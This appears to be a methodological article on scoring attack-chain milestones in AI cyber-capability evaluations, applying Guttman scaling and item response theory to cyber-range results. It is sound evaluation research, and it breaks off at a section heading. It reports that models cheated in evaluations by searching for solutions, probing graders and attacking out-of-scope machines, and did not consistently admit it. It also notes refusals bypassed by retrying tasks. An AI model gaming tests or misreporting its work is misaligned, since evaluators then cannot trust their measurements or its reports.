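# Scoring attack-chain milestones as a difficulty scale in dangerous capability evaluations

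## Attack chains, milestones and what it means to order them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a particular kind of serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone acquire weapons. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. The paper also proposes a blunt rule that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims are bad.

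Serious attacks take many steps, so evaluators usually test an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In practice, this means a language model with tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools.

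Cyberattack capabilities are usually tested on a cyber range, a simulated network where people or programs can practise attacks without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has built several. The best known is "The Last Ones", an imitation company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as having 32 steps and says it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Such a series of steps, from entering the network to spreading to other machines and reaching the target, is called an attack chain. AISI's ranges of this type have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even completing the whole chain only shows success against a weakly guarded network.

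End-to-end success, meaning that an agent completes the whole chain from its beginning in one run, is the obvious score for an agent on a range, but it may be too rare to separate one model from another. A run is one attempt by one model with fixed tools, instructions and budget. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses ten hacking puzzles, in each of which the agent has to take full control of a machine and retrieve a hidden string. In preliminary testing, no agent completed any of them. A completion score would give all those agents zero, whether they had found nothing or stopped one step short. The team therefore divided each puzzle into checkpoints drawn from published solutions and gave a point for each one reached. The ten models tested next differed on this score, and the best of them reached 35% of the checkpoints on average.

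These checkpoints are milestones, meaning checkable events that mark progress along an attack chain. Most benchmarks still don't score them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) covers 19 benchmarks, and only four give partial credit for milestones or stages.

Even when some runs complete the attack, a milestone average needs careful reading because it mixes them with partial runs. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. AISI reports an average of 22 out of 32 steps across all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway.

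By the end of 2026, full success was no longer rare for the strongest models. Zero Energy is a harder AISI range with stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Pass-or-fail scoring is enough to separate the older model from the newer two, but only milestones could show how close the older model came. Neither score can separate the two newer models, since both would have reached every milestone. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours for one and 42.6 hours for the other, a difference that counting steps cannot measure.

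### Four orders

Evaluators number their milestones, and readers naturally take step 7 to represent more of something than step 6. What that something is depends on which order the numbers follow, and there are at least four possible orders.

Order in time is the sequence in which an agent, or the designer's model solution, goes through the steps. Order of dependency is based on what must be in place before a step becomes possible. A milestone is gated if an agent cannot attempt it before reaching the previous one. Order of impact ranks steps by how much harm each allows. Order of difficulty ranks them by how many models complete them, regardless of how complicated they look to an expert. This sense of difficulty is narrower than the everyday one and comes from psychometrics, the statistics of mental tests and questionnaires. For example, *The Attitudes to Ageing Questionnaire*, a study of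 a survey for older people, counts an item as more difficult if its average score is lower.

An invented attack on a clinic shows how much the four can differ. The attack has four milestones, and twenty imaginary models have tried each one. Every model got a prepared start at each milestone, meaning a run that begins as if the earlier milestones had already been reached, so that early failures wouldn't hide later abilities.

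| Milestone | Place in time | What must come first | Harm it allows (1 = least) | Models that manage it, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry: use of one office computer | 1 | Nothing | 1 | 9 |
| Records: a copy of the patients' files | 2 | Entry | 3 | 14 |
| Control: administrator rights over the network | 3 | Entry | 4 | 4 |
| Shutdown: the clinic's machines stop | 4 | Control | 2 | 19 |

The milestones happen one after another, but their dependencies fork after Entry because Control does not need Records. Records does more harm than Shutdown, although it comes earlier, because nobody can recall leaked medical files, whereas the clinic can undo a shutdown from its backups within a day. Control ranks highest for harm because it allows both. From easiest to hardest, the order is Shutdown, Records, Entry, Control. Shutdown is easiest because almost any model that already holds administrator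 rights can turn machines off.

Now suppose that the evaluators drop the prepared starts and run every model from the beginning of the chain. No model can reach Shutdown without Control, so Shutdown can never have more successes than Control. A tally of these runs would put Shutdown last or tied for last, and a reader would take it for one of the hardest steps, even though it is easy once a model gets there. The ranking would look like an order of difficulty when it came from the dependency between steps, and nobody could tell the difference from full runs alone.

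The count of milestones can also mislead. A model that reaches Entry and Records scores 2, and so does a model that reaches Entry and Control but overlooks the files, even though sixteen of the twenty models cannot reach Control.

Published benchmarks often combine two of these orders. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) arranges hacking skills in a ladder whose rungs are "ordered by impact", and each rung is also meant to make the next one possible. That may be a sensible way to build a ladder, but finding out whether fewer models can manage the higher rungs requires results from many models.

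### Two questions about a count

Scoring milestones as a difficulty scale raises two questions: whether reaching milestone 5 implies the ability to do milestones 1 to 4, and whether a higher count means more of one ability. Evaluators and their readers tend to answer yes to both without checking. A chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, has the caption "Higher success rate indicates greater cyber capability". That is a fair reading of a large gap on a broad test, but it is an assumption when two models are a few steps apart on one chain.

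Zero Energy is a real example of why the answer to the first question is not automatically yes. Its designers meant an attacker to take over the outward-facing machines before reaching the protected services inside, but Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the model reach those services without doing so. A model that finishes this way has not shown whether it can do the step it skipped, because that step was required in the designers' plan but not in the actual network. This can happen in any range without a planted path, since the agent chooses its own route. An evaluator can instead make the answer yes by definition. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a benchmark with three objectives in sequence and credits the third only if the agent has reached the first two in order.

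The second question is harder, because a chain may draw on several abilities at once. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that the record of steps cannot show why. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for that step or the capacity to keep a long plan going. If both matter, two models could stall at the same place for different reasons, and one number could not rank them on both abilities.

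Research on safety benchmarks provides some evidence for this worry. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 language models to eight such benchmarks. Most of the differences between models could be explained only with three separate factors, which were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. The parallel is loose, because those benchmarks measure conduct and not attack skill. But "cyber capability" is at least as broad a label as "safety", so it may also cover several separate traits.

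### Items, respondents and latent ability

The same two questions came up in schools long before anyone tested an AI agent. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) reproduces a small example with five people and five skills: counting, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The first person can only count. The second can also add, the third can also subtract, and so on up to the fifth, who has all five skills.

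In testing terms, each skill is an item and each person is a respondent. The test is meant to measure a latent ability, here skill at arithmetic, that is not observed directly. A statistical model infers this ability, usually written θ, from the pattern of successes and failures. In an attack chain, the milestones are the items, and the models or their individual runs are the respondents. The response matrix has one row for each model or run and one column for each milestone, and it records whether the milestone was reached, failed or never attempted.

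The arithmetic example is special because so few patterns occur in it. Five items that a person either passes or fails allow 2⁵ = 32 different patterns. If the items are strictly cumulative, so that whoever passes one also passes all the easier ones, only six of the 32 remain, one for each total from 0 to 5. A total of 3 then identifies which three items the person passed, whereas without the cumulative order it could come from any of ten combinations. The 32 steps of The Last Ones allow more than four billion patterns, of which only 33 are cumulative. A cumulative scale is attractive because, when the order holds, a reader can work out from a total of 18 steps exactly which steps were completed.

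The comparison with a school test fails in one respect, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject. A pupil who cannot subtract still sees the division question and may answer it, but an agent that fails a gated milestone never reaches the next one. If every milestone in a chain is gated, only the cumulative patterns can occur, so the response matrix is guaranteed to be perfectly ordered, whatever the models are good or bad at. In a school test, the same order would be a finding about arithmetic.

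Four methods from the testing tradition bear on these questions:

- With Guttman scaling, an analyst predicts that everyone who passes a harder item also passes the easier ones, and counts the answers that break the prediction.
- Mokken scaling keeps Guttman's idea of an order but allows for chance, and *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* stresses that it does so without prescribing the exact curve by which success rises with ability.
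- Item response theory supplies such a curve, a formula for the probability that a respondent of given ability passes an item of given difficulty, so that models and milestones receive positions on the same scale.
- Equating puts results from two different tests on one scale by means of items or respondents that both tests share, which is what a comparison between two attack scenarios requires.

### From attitude surveys to AI agents

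Louis Guttman, an American sociologist at Cornell University, advised the research branch of the US Army during the Second World War. According to the encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale*, he used his procedure during the war to build a number of attitude scales. He published the idea in 1944. A standard illustration is a set of five questions about whether the respondent would accept immigrants in the country, in the town, in the neighbourhood, next door, and as a child's spouse. Someone who says yes to the last will presumably say yes to the others. No question is gated, since every respondent answers all five, and a contrary pattern could turn up.

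Guttman's model did not allow for error, but real respondents make errors. Probabilistic versions followed over the next three decades. Frederic Lord worked out much of the formal theory in the early 1950s at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simple model now named after him in 1960, and the Dutch social scientist Robert Mokken published a less demanding one in 1971. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, count Guttman among the founders of the modern theory, along with Lord, Louis Thurstone and Clyde Coombs. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, researchers now almost never use Guttman's original technique to construct attitude scales, because simpler methods are adequate.

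AI evaluators came to ordered milestones separately, because they wanted to give partial credit. Shevlane and colleagues made the case for dangerous capability evaluations in 2023. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that PentestGPT, an early project on using language models for hacking, already split its test targets into subtasks. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues had tasks that agents almost never completed, so they divided each task into ordered milestones and started the agent afresh from a prepared state at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues later gave this method a statistical basis in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026).

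## Choosing milestones and recording each run

When evaluators divide an attack into milestones, they must decide what proves that a run has reached a milestone, how finely to divide the chain, how to treat routes they didn't plan, how to spread the milestones across the range of difficulty, and how large a budget to allow. Each of these decisions can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

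### What counts as reaching a milestone

The traditional proof of success is a flag, a secret string hidden on the target machine. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's early tests, explains that flags are attractive because a program only has to check whether the agent's answer matches the string. But a single flag doesn't measure partial progress. To do that, evaluators can score the log of a run against checkpoints fixed in advance, or have an automatic grader read the log and summarise where the agent got stuck. For cyber ranges, Ghanem wants evidence of effects, such as whether stolen data left the network or whether the agent influenced a piece of industrial equipment.

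A flag is weak evidence on its own because an agent can sometimes get it without carrying out the attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for the answer, or attacked machines outside the task. The Decoder reports that the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher because AISI counted attempts with an automated monitor, which can miss some. Asking the agent is also unreliable, since models did not consistently admit to cheating. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheat that was missed.

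The exact wording of a milestone can change a run's score. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models access to internal resources but no login credentials. That accident would count as a success under a milestone worded "reaches the internal network", but not under one worded "holds valid credentials for the internal network".

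### How finely to divide the chain

The invented clinic's four milestones are Entry, Records, Control and Shutdown. Records and Control both require Entry, but neither requires the other. In run A, the agent achieves Entry and Records. In run B, it achieves Entry, Control and Shutdown but never looks for the patients' files.

Suppose the designers split Records into five milestones: find the file server, open it, find the patients' folder, pack the files, and copy them out. All five are easy, and an agent that can do one can do the rest.

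| Milestones counted | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Records split into five | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Neither agent has done anything different, yet the ranking has reversed.

In a strictly gated chain, where each milestone requires the one before it, splitting a milestone can't reverse the order of two single runs, because the run that gets further has reached everything the other one has. Splitting can still change how two models' averages compare. For example, in a gated chain of four milestones, a model that always stops after the second averages 2. A model that fails immediately in half its runs and completes the chain in the rest also averages 2. If the designers split the first milestone into five, the averages become 6 and 4, which puts the model that never completes the attack ahead.

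Splitting a milestone in two is useful if some runs stop between the two parts. Designers rarely know in advance where that will happen, so it makes sense to record small steps and, when scoring, merge any milestones that runs always reach together. AISI's charts of The Last Ones partly follow this approach, plotting all 32 steps but also drawing lines at a smaller set of named milestones. The terminology varies, though, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts all 32 steps as milestones.

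### Routes the designers did not plan

Constantin (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find. Designers who plant a path can list its steps in advance. Zero Energy had no such path, and AISI reports that the models got in by routes nobody had planted.

For a range like that, a milestone has to name a result and leave the technique open. An agent can reach "Administrator rights over the network" by stealing a password or by exploiting a software flaw. If the milestone were "Cracks the administrator's password", an agent that exploited the flaw would get no credit, although it had got just as far.

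Some routes will still bypass a milestone. It is safer to record a bypassed milestone as not attempted than to credit it as reached. Crediting it would assume that an agent that reaches a later milestone could also have reached the earlier one, and a test of the scale has to find out whether that is true.

### Spreading milestones over difficulty

An average weights every milestone equally, so the difficulty level with the most milestones has the most influence on the score. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of this unevenness, both of which place every item on a difficulty axis from 0 to 1. The first is how far items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread, and the second is the width of the largest empty stretch.

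For example, five milestones might have difficulties of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.90. To be evenly spread at 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, they would have to move by 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0, an average of 0.18. The largest gap, from 0.25 to 0.90, is 0.65 wide. A model could improve from about 0.3 to about 0.8 and its count would hardly change, because no milestones lie between those levels. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a stretch no wider than the largest gap can be impossible to detect, however often the evaluators repeat the test. Of the 25 benchmarks they analysed, 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread. An even spread is their default for evaluators with no reason to care more about one level than another. An evaluator who mainly wants to know when models become dangerous might reasonably cluster milestones at the hard end.

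Gaps in difficulty are easier to fill in a question-and-answer test than in an attack chain, where the designer cannot add steps as freely. Sun and colleagues added three rewritten questions to a benchmark and cut the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. In a chain, if a model fails a hard early step, the evaluator also cannot see whether it could have completed the later ones.

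Designers also have to guess a range's difficulty before any model has tried it, and they can guess badly. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy range, and two models solved it the first time they were tested. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterward, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Which budget to fix

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in each run. If the limit is low, a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of the limit on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones, and found that higher limits raised scores substantially on several of them. Newer models generally reached higher scores when the limit was high, so a low fixed limit can understate progress from one generation to the next.

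A low token limit can keep results comparable over the years. For this reason, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimates how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate this measure. The limit on The Last Ones is 100 million tokens, and even that may be too low to show the most a model can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit.

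McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a function of compute instead of at one budget. For an attack chain, this takes little extra work if evaluators record how many tokens a run had used when it reached each milestone. They can then use the log of a 100-million-token run to see which milestones it had reached by 10 million tokens. The result may differ slightly from that of a real 10-million-token run, since an agent that knows its budget is small may work differently.

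Runs with the same token budget can also differ widely in cost. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for each run of Opus.

The feedback an agent gets is also part of the set-up. In the runs on The Last Ones that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, models learned whether they had completed the whole task but got no signal of partial progress. Announcing each milestone as the agent reached it would make the test easier.

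### Reached, failed, never attempted

A response matrix with only ones and zeros doesn't show whether an agent failed a milestone or never got to attempt it. Suppose four of ten runs reach milestone 5, and three of those four go on to reach milestone 6. If every unattempted milestone counts as a failure, milestone 6 has a success rate of 30% and looks hard. Among the runs that had the chance to attempt it, the rate is 75%. That rate may make the milestone look too easy, because the four runs that got that far may be the stronger ones. Correcting for this takes a statistical model of steps that depend on each other, and the model needs a matrix that records unattempted milestones separately from failures.

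The matrix therefore needs three codes. "Reached" means that the evidence for the milestone is present. "Failed" means that the agent could have attempted the milestone, took at least one action aimed at it, and didn't succeed. "Never attempted" covers all other cases, whether an earlier failure blocked the milestone or the agent took a different route.

For example, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range centred on industrial control systems. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, and AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. Scoring the industrial steps as zero would have suggested such a weakness. AISI reports that a newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts the following month.

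Each run also needs a note of why it ended, because the same blank can come from very different events.

A refusal is evidence about a model's conduct or its safeguards, so the right code for it is "never attempted". Evaluators who want to measure ability try to remove refusals beforehand. In the joint test of Kimi K3 described by NIST, the closed American models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled code). AISI got past the refusals by retrying the tasks. If AISI had scored them as failures, the model would have looked worse at reverse engineering than it was.

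When an agent gives up or declares itself finished before using all its tokens, the milestone it was working on counts as failed and later milestones count as never attempted. A run that exhausts its token budget is scored the same way, but the failure applies only to that budget. Distinguishing these two cases lets evaluators identify which runs are worth repeating with more tokens.

Infrastructure faults need the most care, since evaluators usually discard the run. GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 11 runs it finished, and EconoTimes reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem halted the twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would have wrongly lowered the success rate from 100% to 92%. Other cases are less clear. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes. A slow server could cause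 that, but so could a model that tends to write very long outputs, in which case the delay is partly due to the model. Evaluators should set the rule for discarding runs before they see the results and apply it to successful runs too, or they may repeat only the runs that went badly.

The task itself can also be faulty. AISI once gave a model a test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. A failure on such a task gives no information about any model, so the task's whole column has to be removed.

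### Four ways to score a run

The simplest score is the number of steps completed. It doesn't show which ones, and, as the clinic example showed, it depends on how finely the designers divided the attack chain.

Another option is to score the deepest milestone that a run reached. Run B of the clinic example scores 4 out of 4 under this rule because it reached Shutdown, and the score doesn't show that the agent missed the patients' files. In a strictly gated chain, the deepest milestone equals the number of steps completed, but the two differ once agents find shortcuts. Published reports don't always make clear which measure they use. AISI writes that Mythos Preview "completed" an average of 22 steps, while NIST writes that Kimi K3 "reached step 17" on average.

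Evaluators can also weight each step by the hours a human expert would need for it. Suppose Entry takes 4 hours, Records 1, Control 10 and Shutdown 1. Run A then scores 5 out of 16 hours and run B scores 15. Splitting Records into five steps doesn't change either score, because the five parts still add up to one hour. This method assumes that steps that take people longer are also harder for an AI, but AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. It also requires an estimate for every step, whereas AISI's posts on The Last Ones give one figure of 20 hours for the whole range.

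The last option is to publish the full list of flags that each run collected. This keeps the most information, but it often can't rank two runs. For example, if run A has the files and run B has control of the network, neither list contains the other. The list also doesn't show whether the agent failed at the missing milestones or never tried them.

For ExploitBench, which tests progressively harder hacking skills, NIST publishes a table of how many of the 41 tasks each model took to each milestone. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall. That score alone doesn't reveal that the model never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, but the table does. The strongest models reached that outcome on 20 tasks on average.

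Evaluators can calculate all of these scores from a matrix with three codes but cannot recover the matrix from any of the scores. This is a strong reason to publish the matrix, whichever score they emphasize.

### Averages on The Last Ones

Mythos Preview's April 2026 result shows how an average can obscure differences between runs. Its mean of 22 steps combines three complete runs with seven that averaged about 17.7 (between 17.0 and 18.4, because the published mean is rounded). The mean is ten steps below the complete runs and about four above the average of the rest.

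The split also changes the comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.6, the runner-up in AISI's test, averaged 16 steps, six fewer than Mythos Preview, and never finished. Among incomplete runs, Mythos Preview's lead is only 1.7 steps, so most of the lead came from the three runs that finished. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, since it removes that model's three best runs and none of Opus 4.6's. Still, a model that finishes in three runs out of ten poses a different danger from one that gets six steps further than Opus 4.6 every time but never finishes.

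Later results, from AISI in May and the joint test with the American government in July, allow the same calculation in some cases.

| Model | Reported | Average steps | Complete runs of 10 | Average of the incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 | 17.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not stated | 6 | – |
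| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | not stated | 3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 | 15.3 |
| Strongest American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 | about 22 |

The last figure is based on the assumption that the average of 28.5 belongs to the two models that completed 6 and 7 runs, which NIST does not say explicitly. If that assumption is correct, the best models by July were completing runs more often and getting further in the runs they failed.

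Kimi K3's average is one step above that of Opus 4.6, but without its one complete run, its average falls to 15.3, slightly below Opus. Ten runs are too few to rank two models this close together. They are also too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is more reliable on this range than the older one, since a gap of 6 against 3 could easily arise by chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, where the older one had none, is some further evidence that the improvement is real. Both versions went by the same name, so a response matrix needs a separate row for each version of a model.

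## Testing for a cumulative order with Guttman's method

Once each milestone has its own column in a response matrix, an analyst can check whether the milestones are cumulative. Guttman's method is the oldest check and needs little more than counting. In a perfect Guttman scale, like the arithmetic skills described earlier, the analyst can reconstruct a model's whole row from its total.

The analyst sorts the columns from the milestone the most models reached to the one the fewest reached, and the rows from the highest total to the lowest. On a perfect scale, all the successes then fill one corner of the table, with no failures among them. Guttman called this sorted table a scalogram. The Stanford AIMS Lab arranges results from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, in much the same way, with eight AI agents as rows and 40 puzzles as columns.

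Real tables contain exceptions. A Guttman error, as Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark, in *Weighted Guttman Errors*, define it, occurs when a respondent fails the easier of two items and passes the harder one. The coefficient of reproducibility condenses the exceptions into one number:

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ total responses)

He and colleagues note that, by convention, a scale is acceptable if its coefficient of reproducibility is at least 0.90. An error in the formula is a single table cell that doesn't fit the cumulative pattern, and there are two common ways to count these cells.

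### One matrix, two error counts

Suppose eight models each try four milestones, A to D, from a prepared start. In the table, 1 means the model reached the milestone and 0 means it failed.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Total | Pattern the total predicts | Cells that differ | Fewest changes to a cumulative pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1111 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1110 | 0 | 0 |
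| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1110 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1110 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1000 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| Models that reach it | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | | 4 | 2 |

Six of the eight rows are cumulative. Model 4 reaches D but fails C, which is easier, and model 7 reaches B but fails A.

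One way to count errors is to compare each model's row with the pattern its total predicts. Model 4 has a total of 3, which predicts 1110, but its actual row is 1101, which differs in two cells. Model 7's row also differs from its predicted pattern in two cells. That makes 4 errors in 32 responses, so the milestones' reproducibility is 1 − 4/32 = 0.875, which is below the standard.

Guttman himself counted errors as the fewest changes that would make a row cumulative. Model 4 needs one, because changing its last 1 to 0 gives 1100, and Model 7 also needs one. That makes 2 errors in 32, so reproducibility is 0.9375 and the same milestones now pass comfortably.

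Linacre (1992) points out in *Stochastic Guttman Order* that Guttman's rule can leave a respondent's position undecided. Changing model 4's failure at C to a success also takes one change and gives 1111, so the rule puts the model at either level 2 or level 4, although it reached three milestones. Comparing rows with their totals always gives one answer, and Linacre reports that the statistics packages SAS and SPSS-X use this method by default. It is the better choice for scoring AI agents because readers will see the total anyway and want to know how much they can infer from it. Evaluators should name the rule they use, because a reproducibility of 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

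With so few models, the result is fragile even when the rule is clear. Under the comparison with totals, each row that breaks the order adds at least two errors, and the 0.90 standard allows only three errors in 32 responses. The scale can therefore meet the standard with one such row, but not with two. If model 7 can usually do A but failed it once by chance, its row still counts as evidence against the order.

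### Reproducibility that comes cheap

A high coefficient may only reflect milestones that nearly every model reaches or nearly every model fails. An analyst could predict those results without knowing the order. Minimum marginal reproducibility is the share of responses the analyst would predict correctly by guessing each milestone's more common result for every model. In the invented matrix, these guesses are correct for 6 models at A, 5 at B, 5 at C and 6 at D, or 22 of 32 responses (0.6875).

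The coefficient of scalability measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the cumulative order fills:

coefficient of scalability = (reproducibility − minimum marginal reproducibility) ÷ (1 − minimum marginal reproducibility)

*Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching handout from California State University, Northridge, calculates scalability for ten people and five questions. Reproducibility is 0.90 and minimum marginal reproducibility is 0.60, so scalability is (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75. For the invented matrix, scalability is 0.60 with four errors and 0.80 with two.

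Scalability also has more than one formula, and its customary standard is about 0.60. The sociologist Herbert Menzel proposed a coefficient in 1953 because reproducibility varies with how common each answer is and with how individual scores are spread. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) quotes Menzel's formula, which divides the number of errors by the maximum that the column totals or the row totals would allow, whichever is smaller, and subtracts the result from 1. In the invented matrix, the columns allow ten errors and the rows six. With Guttman's count of two errors, Menzel's coefficient is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, just above Menzel's suggested standard of 0.60 to 0.65.

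Reproducibility can also be compared with the value expected if the milestones were unrelated. Kenny and Rubin (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, proposed two ways to calculate this value. One treats the items as independent of each other, and the other also takes account of differences between respondents. If eight models reached A to D independently at the rates in the matrix, comparing their results with the patterns predicted by their totals would give seven errors on average. Reproducibility would then be 0.78, so the observed 0.875 is weaker evidence of a cumulative order than it looks. The scalability coefficient H in Mokken's method builds on this comparison with chance.

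The choice of models also affects reproducibility. Linacre simulated tests in which success became more likely with ability but was never certain. Reproducibility hardly depended on the number of items or people, but it rose when the people differed more in ability, and reaching 0.90 took a wide spread. An evaluator can therefore raise the coefficient by adding several very weak and very strong models to a table, without changing the milestones. Linacre concluded that, for anyone using the Rasch model, these coefficients "have little to offer in evaluating data quality". That seems right for telling good scales from slightly flawed ones. But when a linguist asked how often pure chance would meet both customary standards, Linacre answered "highly unlikely", so a good result on an open test is still some evidence that the pattern isn't due to chance alone.

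Analysts can also reach the standard by changing or dropping items. The encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale* describes researchers doing this until they can reproduce over 90% of the responses. In the invented matrix, dropping D, the hardest milestone, is enough. Model 4's row becomes 110, which is cumulative, so only model 7's two errors remain among 24 responses, and reproducibility rises from 0.875 to 0.917. But on an attack chain, the hardest milestone may well be the one that matters most. An evaluator who wants to drop milestones should use one set of models to choose which ones, then test the shortened scale on another set.

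### Why a gated chain always passes

All of these coefficients assume that a model could have broken the order. In a chain where every milestone is gated, it can't.

The proof is short. Write X₁ = 1 if a run reaches the first milestone and X₁ = 0 if it doesn't, and do the same for the later ones. Gating means that a run can reach milestone j + 1 only if it has reached milestone j, so Xⱼ₊₁ can never be larger than Xⱼ. It follows that

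X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ … ≥ Xₖ

for every run on a chain of k milestones. The only rows that satisfy this are a series of ones followed by a series of zeros. Each of those rows is exactly the pattern its total predicts, so there are no errors and reproducibility is 1. The column totals also fall or stay level along the chain, so sorting the milestones by difficulty returns the order in which the designers arranged them.

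The proof does not depend on the models' abilities. Suppose that four milestones test four unrelated skills and that every model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If each milestone is tested from a prepared start, all 16 pass/fail patterns are equally likely and only 5 are cumulative, so about 69% of models would break the order. If the same models ran the chain from the beginning, no model would break the order.

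Rerunning the invented matrix as a gated chain has the same effect. Model 4 fails C and never reaches D, so its row changes from 1101 to 1100. Model 7 fails A and never reaches B, so its row changes from 0100 to 0000. The other six rows don't change. Reproducibility is now 1 by either counting rule, although the models have the same abilities as before.

The correction for easy and hard milestones doesn't reveal the problem. The numbers of models that reach A to D are now 6, 4, 3 and 1, and minimum marginal reproducibility happens to be 0.6875 again. The coefficient of scalability is therefore also 1. The table no longer shows the two most interesting facts about these models, that model 4 can do D and that model 7 can do B.

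Combining several runs of each model doesn't help. If a model gets credit for every milestone that any of its runs reached, the combined row is still cumulative, because the run that got furthest also reached every earlier milestone. Marking the later milestones as never attempted instead of failed is more accurate, but it doesn't help either, because a Guttman error requires a success after a failure and the gate prevents that.

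A scoring rule can have the same effect as a gate in the network. Because RangeFactory credits its objectives only in order, its scores would form a perfect scale even if agents found another way to the last objective. In an example from education, He and colleagues designed an algorithm that sorts posts in online course forums into topics and favours topics that fit a Guttman scale. Reproducibility was close to 1 with this preference and 0.60 without it. The preference suited their aim of finding topics that formed a scale, but the high coefficient mostly confirms that the algorithm worked as intended.

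### Designs that can fail the test

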